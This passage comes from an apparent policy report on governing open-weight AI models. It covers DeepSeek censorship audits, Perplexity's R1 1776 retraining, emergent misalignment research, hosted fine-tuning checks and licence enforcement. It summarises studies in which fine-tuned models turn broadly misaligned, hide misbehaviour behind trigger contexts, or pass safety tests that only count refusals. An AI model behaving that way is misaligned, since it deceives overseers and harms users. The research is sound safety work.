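Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* describes the political test as 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

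These percentages are much lower than those of Naseh and colleagues, but the two groups counted different things. Naseh and colleagues counted refusals and stock statements in replies on topics chosen for their sensitivity. CAISI looked for particular false or misleading claims, which a reply that changes the subject may not contain.

CAISI later repeated the test with more questions and a longer list of talking points, so the new scores cannot be compared with the old ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December 2025, reports that R1-0528 agreed with about 26% of the talking points when questioned in Chinese, and calls it the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI, scored about the same in Chinese but only 7% in English, so testing it in English alone would have made it seem fairly open.

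CAISI's findings on R1 fit with the academic work, and there is little reason to doubt their direction. But the evaluation was part of a commercial and political contest. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had ordered evaluations of Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced this one as proof that "American AI dominates". The political test covered only Chinese official narratives, so it cannot show whether American models repeat American ones. CAISI could judge the models in public and warn people about them, but it had no power to make DeepSeek change them. By CAISI's count, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

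### How Perplexity retrained R1

Perplexity made *R1 1776*, whose name recalls the year of the American Declaration of Independence, without waiting for a government to act. In the model card, Perplexity wrote that it aimed to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship and provide "unbiased, accurate, and factual information" without loss of reasoning ability.

Human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, Perplexity then built a program to recognise text about those topics in several languages, used it to pick out 40,000 sensitive prompts, and fine-tuned R1 on selected questions and answers. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* adds that the prompts came from users. 40,000 prompts is a modest amount of data for a model of this size, since DeepSeek used about twenty times as many samples to make its distilled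 models.

eWeek gives a before-and-after example. Asked how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of the chip company Nvidia, R1 made no forecast and restated China's claim to the island. R1 1776 discussed the financial risks, including possible Chinese retaliation through export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

Perplexity assembled more than 1,000 test questions in several languages, and human reviewers and language models judged how often the new model evaded a question or gave an overly sanitised answer. Perplexity reported that R1 1776 remained fully uncensored on this test and did as well as R1 in mathematics and reasoning. It published the weights under the MIT licence.

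Naseh and colleagues, who also found no refusals or stock answers in R1 1776, then checked whether its answers were true. For 600 of their questions, they compared R1 1776's answers with those R1 gave once they had got it to respond properly. OpenAI's o3, used as a judge, rated R1's answer more accurate in 62.5% of cases, and GPT-4.1 did so in 58%. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy. GPT-4.1 marked both claims false, with the note that Qin had signed the charter but not written it.

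Language models are imperfect judges of Chinese history, and their preference for one answer over another does not measure how many errors either contains. Still, the result is a problem for Perplexity's claim of accuracy. The retrained model had learned to answer questions about dissidents, but it invented some of what it said about them. A regulator who counted only refusals would have given the model a perfect score and missed these inventions.

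### The refusals that came back

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) built a program that searches for topics a model refuses to discuss, instead of working through a fixed list. For each candidate topic, the program generates six requests and counts the topic as forbidden if the model fails to help with at least half of them. They ran it on a smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion weights, that Perplexity had made from the largest of DeepSeek's distilled models.

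At its full 16 bits per weight, the model refused none of the politically sensitive topic groups compared, but a copy compressed to 8 bits per weight refused ten of them. When asked to explain the 1989 events in Tiananmen Square, the full version described the protests and the crackdown, while the compressed copy responded that it could not answer.

People who compress a model usually expect it to behave much as before, but the experiment shows that the refusals could return without anyone wanting them. A plausible explanation, which the experiment does not establish, is that Perplexity's fine-tuning had made many small adjustments to the weights, and rounding the weights erased enough of those adjustments to bring the refusals back.

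The problem also affected Perplexity's customers. The company had evaluated the full version during development, but an engineer confirmed to the researchers that its API was running the compressed one. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues also used Perplexity's API and got no refusals, perhaps because they tested the larger model or ran their tests after the fix.

The two groups also report different results for the distilled model that Perplexity started from. Naseh and colleagues found that it censored 0.15% of their questions, whereas the program built by Rager and colleagues found refusals in every group of politically sensitive topics. These results could both be right, because a search designed to find refusals will turn up cases that a fixed set of questions misses. However, such a search is a poor measure of how often an ordinary user would meet a refusal.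 Someone who read only one of the papers would get the wrong impression of the model.

### Who inherits a default and who can change it

Perplexity's page on Hugging Face lists R1 1776 as one of 285 fine-tuned versions of R1. Someone who fine-tunes R1 to write software or answer tax questions has little reason to change what it says about Taiwan, so many of those versions probably keep DeepSeek's political answers, as unmodified copies certainly do. If a public body could influence the defaults of a popular base model, it would therefore affect many products whose makers had never thought about the matter. China's experience is good evidence for this, since its rules for domestic services have shaped answers far outside the country.

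The distilled models suggest that a model inherits defaults more reliably from the weights it starts with than from the answers it is trained on. They started as Llama and Qwen models, were trained on R1's output, and by Naseh and colleagues' measure picked up almost none of its censorship. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports a similar result from July 2026. The American company CTGT trained a new model on the output of DeepSeek's V4 Flash, expecting it to inherit some of the censorship, and concluded that the censorship could be undone. A regulator who reviewed R1's defaults would have learned little about models that carry the DeepSeek name but started from another company's weights.

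Anyone with a reason to change a model's political answers can make them more censored or less. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan, a number one person could prepare in an afternoon. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and became more evasive on other sensitive Chinese topics. Its scores in mathematics and science barely fell.

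Most readers outside China will think Perplexity improved R1, and the evidence indicates that it did make the model far more willing to discuss Chinese politics. But Perplexity could have removed DeepSeek's standard for political answers whether that standard was good or bad. Suppose a citizens' assembly in Taiwan had persuaded DeepSeek to train R1 to describe the island's status in balanced terms. Perplexity, or a company with much worse motives, could have retrained those answers just as easily.

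The public did not choose the replacement standard either. Perplexity, a company, decided which 300 topics mattered, which answers counted as factual and when the model was good enough to publish. Its standard may well be better than the Chinese government's, but people in Taiwan or Xinjiang had no more say in it than in the original.

Publics abroad are in much the same position when nobody retrains the model. CEPA, an American think tank, describes an Estonian report on DeepSeek's answers about the war in Ukraine. When asked about the atrocities in Bucha, the model vaguely acknowledged international concern and added, unprompted, that China had consistently supported peace and dialogue. Estonians can publish that finding, and Estonian companies can choose another model or retrain this one, but Article 4 of the Measures will still reflect what Beijing wants.

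### Testing without permission

Almost everything known about R1's political training comes from people who did not need DeepSeek's permission to study the model. Tse and colleagues consider such outside scrutiny one of the main benefits of open weights.

Auditors of a hosted chatbot can see only its final behaviour, so they may be unable to tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter. With the weights, they can run the model alone to find out. The weights also stay the same, so a second team can repeat the test months later, whereas a company can change its app overnight. Rager and colleagues' search needs more control over a model than most companies' APIs allow, including those for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok. NIST reported that CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 itself on rented cloud processors for its 2026 evaluation, so DeepSeek could not treat the examiner differently from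 anyone else.

As with gpt-oss, though, each verdict applies only to the weights that were tested. Even a perfect audit of R1 in January 2025 would have been wrong about R1 1776 by the end of February, and an audit of the 16-bit R1 1776 would have been wrong about the 8-bit copy. Fine-tuning can also change a model's values by accident. At one point, Perplexity's page for the full-sized R1 1776 listed 12 compressed versions and 11 further fine-tunes. An auditor would need to test each of these separately, along with any private versions.

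Rager and colleagues sensibly conclude that auditors should test the final model that people use. But that model is often available only through a company's API, where outsiders lose most of the advantages of open weights. The researchers could see that Perplexity's service was refusing questions that the published model answered, but they couldn't be sure which version the company was running until one of its engineers told them.

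## Emergent misalignment and fine-tuning on a developer's own servers

Perplexity retrained R1 to change its political answers. Most companies that fine-tune a model have a more ordinary purpose, such as getting it to write code in the house style, but they may change its values without meaning to. In 2025, researchers found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it praise Nazi ideology and give illegal advice in conversations unrelated to programming. GPT-4o's weights are not public, so the retrained model existed only on OpenAI's servers, where the company could test it, monitor it or switch it off.

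### How hosted fine-tuning works

In hosted fine-tuning, a customer sends training examples to a developer, which trains a version of its model on them and runs the result. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, describes the steps. The customer prepares a file of sample requests, each with the answer the model should give. The file must contain at least ten examples, and OpenAI has seen improvements with 50 to 100. The customer uploads the file, picks a base model such as GPT-4.1 and starts the job. OpenAI then trains the new model and tests it. If the model passes, the customer can use it through the API but never receives the weights.

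All four powers of continuing oversight remain under this arrangement, but the developer holds them, not a public body. Every request to the customer's model passes through OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI's *Safety best practices* lists safety classifiers and misalignment monitoring among the safeguards the company itself applies. OpenAI can judge the model by its own policies and refuse to run it until the customer fixes the problem. It can then test the corrected version, knowing that no other copy is in use.

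OpenAI fairly routinely withdraws customers' fine-tuned models as it retires old products. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of products it is retiring, gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. The company normally gives at least six months' notice for its main models but reserves the right to move faster for safety or legal reasons. Customers who prefer an old model cannot keep it without OpenAI's agreement.

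### Insecure code and unrelated answers

The insecure-code experiment first appeared as a preprint in February 2025. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) described it again, with new tests, in the *Nature* paper *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests.

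The researchers then asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o eight open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used a second model to score the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. They named the effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow task.

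Betley and colleagues trained control models to narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, so the flaws in the code mattered. Models trained on the same insecure code also did not become misaligned in this way when the users in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The researchers therefore suspect that the original examples caused misalignment because they implied malicious intent, since the assistant in them slipped flaws into users' programs without telling them.

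The remaining controls were models trained to comply with harmful requests. They complied but showed no broad misalignment. The insecure-code models mostly still refused openly harmful requests while giving harmful answers to innocent ones. Such a model could easily pass a safety test that only counts refusals.

The 20% figure is on the high side. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original researchers selected the eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o with their own tests. Betley and colleagues found a rate of about 50% on the selected questions in GPT-4.1, a newer model.

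### Which open models are affected

Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It appeared even in the version that Alibaba had not yet trained to act as an assistant, so safety training can't be the sole cause. They also review work by other researchers, who fine-tuned open models with 32 billion weights or fewer on bad medical, financial and sporting advice instead of code and found misalignment rates of up to 40%.

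In a larger comparison with more mixed results, Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models twice each on insecure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, became clearly misaligned both times. The gpt-oss models were not affected. Across the whole set, including GPT-4o, larger models were more susceptible.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with model size. They trained eight open models on each of 13 data sets and measured changes in eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565 and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.001. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points of ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes rather than misalignment. Qwen3.8's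 score may be low because the training method had little effect on its unusual internal design.

The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. When Domingues and colleagues asked their insecure-code models the original eight questions, the average rate of misaligned answers was also zero. For their models trained on wrong financial advice, the average was 18%. A small model that barely changes after training on insecure code may therefore still change considerably after training on other data, and a regulator would be unwise to exempt it because of its size.

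### The "toxic persona"

OpenAI researchers have offered the most influential explanation of emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many patterns, some of which match recognisable themes. They compared these patterns in GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice. The pattern that most strongly controlled misalignment, which they called the "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

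On this account, GPT-4o learned from its original training text how different kinds of people talk, including villains. Fine-tuning on sabotaged code makes the model more likely to talk like a villain, because villains are more likely to write such code. The model then also expresses a villain's views about women, money and world domination.

Later work supports much of this. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open-weight models and linked them to web pages about villainous characters and domination. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), blocking such a pattern throughout fine-tuning kept broad misalignment at 0%, compared with 27.5% when random patterns were blocked. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* gives one reason the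 misalignment spreads. A model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but misbehaving in general is a more stable and efficient solution. Experts surveyed in advance did not predict the effect.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on how robust the effect is. It reports that the effect depends heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data, and suggests that some of it may come from quirks of the data and tests. Even if the persona is real, such details could determine whether it appears, which would make the result of any particular fine-tuning job harder for a regulator to predict.

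### Reversing it and hiding it

Schreiber and Goldstein think developers can mostly avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training earlier. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before any misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, an earlier saved version had at least 90% of the skill and no significant misalignment. Betley and colleagues had been more pessimistic, because in Qwen2.5-Coder the skill and the misalignment grew together. Schreiber and Goldstein's evidence covers more models and is probably the better guide. Stopping early still requires someone to test the saved versions for the relevant behaviour.

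Retraining afterwards also seems, at first sight, to work remarkably well. After Wang and colleagues trained the misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. *An Emergent Mirage* describes a similarly quick recovery but attributes most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, further training could repeatedly push the models into misalignment and out again.

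A more serious problem is that a fix may only hide the misbehaviour. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, used OpenAI's API to fine-tune GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the misbehaviour returned when the researchers set the same questions at sea. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip, and never when told that the user was bored on a road trip.

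They found the same pattern with insecure code when they worded or formatted the questions to resemble the training examples:

| Model and training | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, questions resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one fifth insecure code and the rest harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless examples | Near zero | 0.41% |
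| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users had asked for | Near zero | 7.1% |

Training on harmless examples afterwards worked far better than mixing them in, though it did not fully remove the problem. The last row shows a retest of one of the original control groups, which had seemed unaffected. Real training data probably also mixes a few bad examples with many good ones, so a good score on standard questions is weak evidence that a customer's model is safe.

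Someone with access to the model's internal activity can look for other signs. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona strengthen when only 5% of the training data was bad, while their behavioural test still gave a score of zero. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict its alignment scores afterwards. OpenAI can run such checks on every model it fine-tunes for a customer, but an outsider with only API access can't.

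### Harmless data can weaken safeguards too

Even fine-tuning on ordinary medical, legal or programming text can make a model comply with harmful requests that it used to refuse, according to several years of research summarised in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026). A rough explanation is that safety training depends on a small part of what the weights encode, and new training overwrites some of it. Researchers dispute, however, how neatly safety separates from other abilities.

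Harmless fine-tuning usually has a milder effect than emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an estimate that it raises the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in one common type of model. They also saw some deterioration in their own models trained on secure code, so they compared their insecure-code models with those rather than with the originals. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and slightly misaligned after only five to ten steps of training on harmless human-written text.

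A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own guidelines could therefore weaken the model's refusals even if its data contains nothing objectionable. Seth and colleagues count more than thirty repair methods. Some adjust the finished weights, and others constrain the fine-tuning itself or train the model to forget harmful material. Another group leaves the weights alone and steers the model's internal activity as it answers, which suits a host well because it can apply the steering to every request. The research doesn't yet show clearly which method to use, because each team has tended to test its own method on its own damaged model.

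### What developers check and who sees the results

After a fine-tuning job, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm, sexual content, illegal acts and propaganda. If too many answers in any category fail, the company blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. These tests would probably catch a model that recommends crimes to bored users. They look less suited to catching one that lies, because none of the categories covers deception. Deception was the behaviour that changed most in nine of the 13 data sets that Domingues and colleagues tried.

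The tests evidently have gaps. Dubiński and colleagues trained their poisonous-recipe models through OpenAI's API and could question them afterwards, so OpenAI's checks did not block those models, though the company may have made an exception for research.

Microsoft, which also sells fine-tuning, described two checks in its 2025 documentation. It screened the customer's data before training, rejecting files with too much hateful, violent or otherwise harmful content, and it tested the finished model before the customer could deploy it. Screening keeps out the most openly harmful material, but it may miss insecure code and wrong advice about car repairs, which contain no hate or violence. Wang and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on wrong car advice was enough to make it suggest robbing a bank to someone who needed money. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals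 in data* reports that a misaligned model can pass its tendencies to another model through innocuous-looking data, even after the data is filtered.

OpenAI shows customers their test results by category, but its guide gives neither the pass thresholds nor the test questions. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that a data set that had passed earlier was now failing and asked whether something had changed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to stop this happening again. The public doesn't get even the category results, and someone using a company's chatbot may not know that it runs on a fine-tuned model.

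### Duties a public body could impose

A public body could make several of these private practices mandatory. It could require hosts to retest every model after fine-tuning, including models trained on harmless data, and to compare the results with the base model's. The tests should cover deception as well as refusals. Because the host holds the customer's data, it could also write some test questions that resemble the training examples, since Dubiński and colleagues found the hidden failures with questions of that kind. The public body could set the pass thresholds itself, or at least require hosts to publish them.

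Hosts could also record each job's base model, data, settings and test results, and keep some of the versions saved during training. OpenAI already saves versions from the last three passes through the data. With these records, an inspector investigating a harmful answer months later could find out whether fine-tuning had caused it. Some of the data will be confidential, such as patients' notes, so a sensible rule might give inspectors the test results routinely and the data only during an investigation.

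If a model failed, the public body could order the host to suspend it, then test the replacement through the same service that customers use. It would also need some assurance that the model it examined and the one customers used were the same version, since Perplexity's own API had misled outsiders on this point. Passing would not certify a model as safe, because the tests are still crude. Domingues and colleagues found that models with identical scores on the original eight questions often differed substantially in at least one behaviour. But the public body would have an actual model to examine and a company that could be made to act.

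Someone could also download gpt-oss-20b and fine-tune it at home on the same bad advice. Seth and colleagues observe that whoever fine-tunes a model is usually best placed to measure or repair the damage. A law that covered this person could require them to retest the model, keep records and stop using it if it fails. But no host would have a record of the training, so an inspector would have to learn of the model from its owner or from someone it had harmed. An order to withdraw the model also might not reach copies the owner had already shared.

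Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, proposes building oversight into the hardware, for example with chips that keep a verifiable log of training runs. This might work in large data centres one day, but it would do little about the computers people already own. Fine-tuning a small model needs so little computing power that those computers will be adequate for years.

Some of OpenAI's customers may soon start fine-tuning models on their own servers. According to its list of retirements, OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026 and will stop training models for existing ones on 6 January 2027. Those who still want a model trained on their own data will have to find another host or download an open-weight model and train it themselves.

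## Llama, ChatBIT and the force of licence conditions

Open-weight models usually come with a licence, and some licences forbid particular uses. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that prohibited military use. Less than a year later, researchers from Chinese army institutes described how they had turned the model into a military chatbot called ChatBIT.

### A military chatbot built on Llama 2

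Six researchers from three Chinese institutions wrote the ChatBIT paper, dated June 2024. Two of the institutions come under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. Pomfret and Pang reported on the paper for Reuters in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* on 1 November 2024.

The researchers had built ChatBIT by fine-tuning a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights to answer questions on military subjects. They wanted it to process intelligence and inform operational decisions, and hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command. They wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this or say whether anyone was using ChatBIT.

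Meta's acceptable use policy forbade using Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Pomfret and Pang that any use of it by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke this policy. Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, doubted that ChatBIT achieved much, because its makers had used only 100,000 military dialogue records, while developers train most such models on trillions of tokens.

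Pineau's comparison is a little unfair, because Meta had already done the training that takes trillions of tokens. Perplexity changed R1's political answers with 40,000 prompts, so 100,000 records could easily change how Llama 2 talks about military matters, though they probably wouldn't make it much cleverer.

Besides the paper on ChatBIT, Pomfret and Pang found one by two researchers at AVIC, a state aerospace company, who had used Llama 2 to work on electronic warfare, and another about using Llama in policing.

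On 4 November, three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that American defence and national security agencies could use Llama, as could contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It made a similar exception for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Meta had presumably been preparing this for longer than three days, but the announcement came within a week of its condemning the Chinese army's use of Llama.

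### How a list of forbidden uses becomes binding

An acceptable use policy on a website is only a statement of what the developer would like. To make it binding, the developer writes a licence that lets people copy, run and change the weights on condition that they follow the policy. The Llama licences incorporate the policy by reference, which means they link to it and make it part of the agreement.

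Suppose a software company fine-tunes Llama for customer service and gives the result to a drone maker. The software company has to pass on a copy of the licence, so the drone maker should learn of the military ban. Google's terms for its Gemma models, quoted in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), similarly required anyone who shared Gemma or a derivative to give the recipient a copy of the agreement. If the drone maker puts the model in a weapon anyway, Meta can terminate the drone maker's licence, and the company then has to stop using the model and delete it.

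This arrangement comes from open-source software. Programmers usually own the copyright in their code, so someone who copies it in breach of the licence may be infringing copyright. American courts have enforced licence conditions on that basis. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that the arrangement mostly fails for AI models. Their analysis mainly concerns American law.

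### Whether anyone owns the weights

American copyright protects work by human authors. In 2023 the US Copyright Office compared writing a prompt for an AI system to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, since the machine determines how the instructions are carried out. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to training. Meta's staff chose the data and the training method for Llama 2, but an automated process set its billions of weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and a model's weights are in effect a procedure for turning questions into answers.

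Meta could reply that courts protect compiled software even though hardly anyone can read its ones and zeros. But compiled software is translated from code that a programmer wrote, and nobody wrote Llama's weights. Meta could also claim copyright in its selection of training data, but that claim is weak if it selected roughly everything available on the web. Most of the texts also belong to other people.

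A developer might even argue that the weights contain copies of text it owns, but few developers will want to, because authors and newspapers make much the same argument when they sue AI companies for copying their work. Developers probably do own the copyright in the software they supply for running a model, but anyone can run the same weights with different software.

Courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights. In 2023 Meta claimed copyright in its weights by sending takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies of the first Llama, but it gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the notices.

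If Meta has no copyright in Llama 2, terminating the licence has little effect, because people don't need Meta's permission to copy the model.

### Relying on a contract instead

A developer without copyright could still sue for breach of contract if the user had agreed to one. Meta makes people accept its terms before they download Llama from its official page, which is good evidence of agreement. But other people upload copies elsewhere, sometimes with the terms changed or missing. Henderson and Lemley found a page where visitors could use a Stable Diffusion image model without seeing any terms.

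Unlike copyright, a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If one of ChatBIT's makers had accepted Meta's terms and handed the files to a colleague, Meta might have had a contract claim against the first researcher but not the second. It could hardly object to the sharing itself, since an open-weight licence allows it.

The user must also have had fair notice of the terms. According to Henderson and Lemley, most American courts accept a conspicuous link on a website. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, because courts have often refused to enforce linked terms when the site didn't make sure the user knew about them. If a model's page never mentions the policy, a developer would struggle to show that users had even a conspicuous link to it.

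American developers also face the problem of preemption. Contracts come under state law, and federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright claims. Courts disagree about how far this goes. In 1996 a federal appeals court, in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, treated contracts as almost always safe from preemption. In 2022 another appeals court stopped Genius, a lyrics website, from using its terms of service against Google, which had copied lyrics that Genius did not own. Two years later a California judge rejected a similar claim by the social network X and accused the company of trying to create a private copyright system.

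The ban on military use would probably hold up in court better than most terms, because it concerns how people use the model and has little to do with copying. Henderson and Lemley think courts are least likely to uphold bans on training rival models and most likely to uphold narrow bans on harmful uses. But they expect defendants to challenge the narrow bans too, and vaguer wording makes a ban weaker.

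Anti-hacking law doesn't fill the gap. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that someone with lawful access to a computer system does not commit a federal hacking offence just by using that access for a forbidden purpose. Henderson and Lemley argue that removing a downloaded model's safeguards isn't hacking either, since the developer has already given the user the whole model.

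### Finding a breach and getting a remedy

Reuters learned of the ChatBIT researchers' work from a paper they wrote about it. Without that paper, outsiders would have had very little to find, since Llama 2 can run on computers that Meta has no access to.

OpenAI was in a much stronger position in January 2024, when a political group used its hosted model to build a bot imitating the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips. OpenAI banned the developer's account for breaking its usage policies, without having to prove that it owned the model or persuade a court to act.

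Meta would have had great trouble suing over ChatBIT. The Academy of Military Science belongs to the Chinese state, which would probably claim immunity in an American court and ignore a judgment against it. A Chinese court is unlikely to order its own army to delete a chatbot for an American company. Meta would also have struggled to claim compensation, since it had given Llama 2 away. Even if the researchers had promised to delete their copies, Meta could not have checked that they had.

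Some people who breach a model's licence would be easier to sue. Stable Diffusion's licence prohibits harassment and harm to others, but some people have used the model to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Henderson and Lemley call this a perfect test case. Yet in December 2024, more than a month after the ChatBIT story, they knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce such terms. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney had sued the owners of websites that offered such images. That suit relied instead on California's law on unfair business practices, which gave a public authority a way to act against the misuse of open models without the developers' help.

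Henderson and Lemley suggest one reason developers hold back from enforcing their licences. AI companies collect training data from websites, sometimes against those sites' terms. A company that persuaded a court to enforce its own terms strictly might help those websites sue it, and if it lost, the ruling might establish that nobody has to follow its licence.

### How many models have a use policy

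Many popular models have no acceptable use policy to enforce. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Only 106 (21.2%) had such a policy, although 85% had an explicit licence. Permissive licences covered 61.4%, including 223 models under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT.

The 500 models include more than chatbots. When Laufer and colleagues analysed Hugging Face, the most-downloaded model was a program for detecting explicit images, which has little need for a ban on military use. The share with a policy may well be different among large language models. Still, Chae and colleagues found that a model's popularity did not predict how well its developer documented safety and governance. The company that made the model mattered much more.

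Permissive licences leave almost no room for a use policy. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without restricting what the work is used for, and it lists all the requirements for redistributing the work. The Open Source Initiative's definition forbids discrimination against any field of activity, so a licence that excludes armies cannot qualify as open source.

Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample. Most have an Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba has also published a usage policy, but neither the licences nor the model pages mention it. Chae and colleagues did not count Qwen among the models with a policy. A company that downloaded Qwen and read everything supplied with it could reasonably conclude that no usage policy applied.

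Chae and colleagues propose a modified Apache licence for AI models, with the use policy attached. They also want model pages to list the earlier models and AI-generated data used to develop each new model. These changes would help notify users of the terms and resolve disputes about which document takes priority. They would do much less to resolve ownership of the weights, since a better-written licence cannot create a copyright that the law doesn't recognise.

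### How restrictions disappear

Restrictions that a developer attaches to a model often disappear as other people build on it. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for software that used any of about 9,000 popular models. They confirmed 362,424 links between a model and an application by checking that the program actually called the model.

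In 35.5% of these links, the application's licence conflicted with the model's. Of these conflicts, 84.9% involved a model with an AI-specific licence and an application with a permissive one. Only 0.4% of the applications linked to a model with an AI-specific licence kept a licence of that kind.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the licence-compatibility rules that Jewitt and colleagues wrote to take account of AI licences. Under two other sets of rules, which cover such licences less fully, only 1.1% and 3.2% of the links had conflicts. A conflict also doesn't mean that anyone has used a model for a forbidden purpose. Many of the programs may contain only a few lines that fetch the model from Hugging Face, and programmers can generally license their own code as they like, provided they pass on the model's terms where required.

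Even so, someone who reads only the application's licence will think they can use the whole product for anything. The conflicts seem more likely to come from carelessness than defiance, since Jewitt and colleagues calculated that choosing a different licence would resolve 86.4% of them.

Laufer and colleagues found a similar drift among the models themselves. In a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, they compared licences across 320,065 links between a model and its derivative. The licence changed in 14.98% of cases, usually towards fewer restrictions. When derivatives of Gemma changed licence, they most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which includes Google's use restrictions.

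Most derivatives therefore kept the same licence, although many had started from a permissive one with no use restrictions to drop. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Derivatives' pages are also shorter, on average about half the length of a base model's, and about 30% of them contain a phrase showing that software wrote at least some of the text. They can easily omit a use policy that is mentioned only on the original page.

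### The move to permissive licences

Some developers have stopped imposing these restrictions on new models. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, after using its own restrictive terms for earlier versions. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reported that Meta did the same in August 2026 with a new model, Muse Glimmer. Restrictions on older models remain, because releasing a new model under a different licence doesn't automatically change the licences of earlier ones.

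| Model family | Main licence | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta's own licence | Yes, through the acceptable use policy |
| Gemma before version 4 | Google's own terms | Yes, through a prohibited use policy |
| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence |
| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence |
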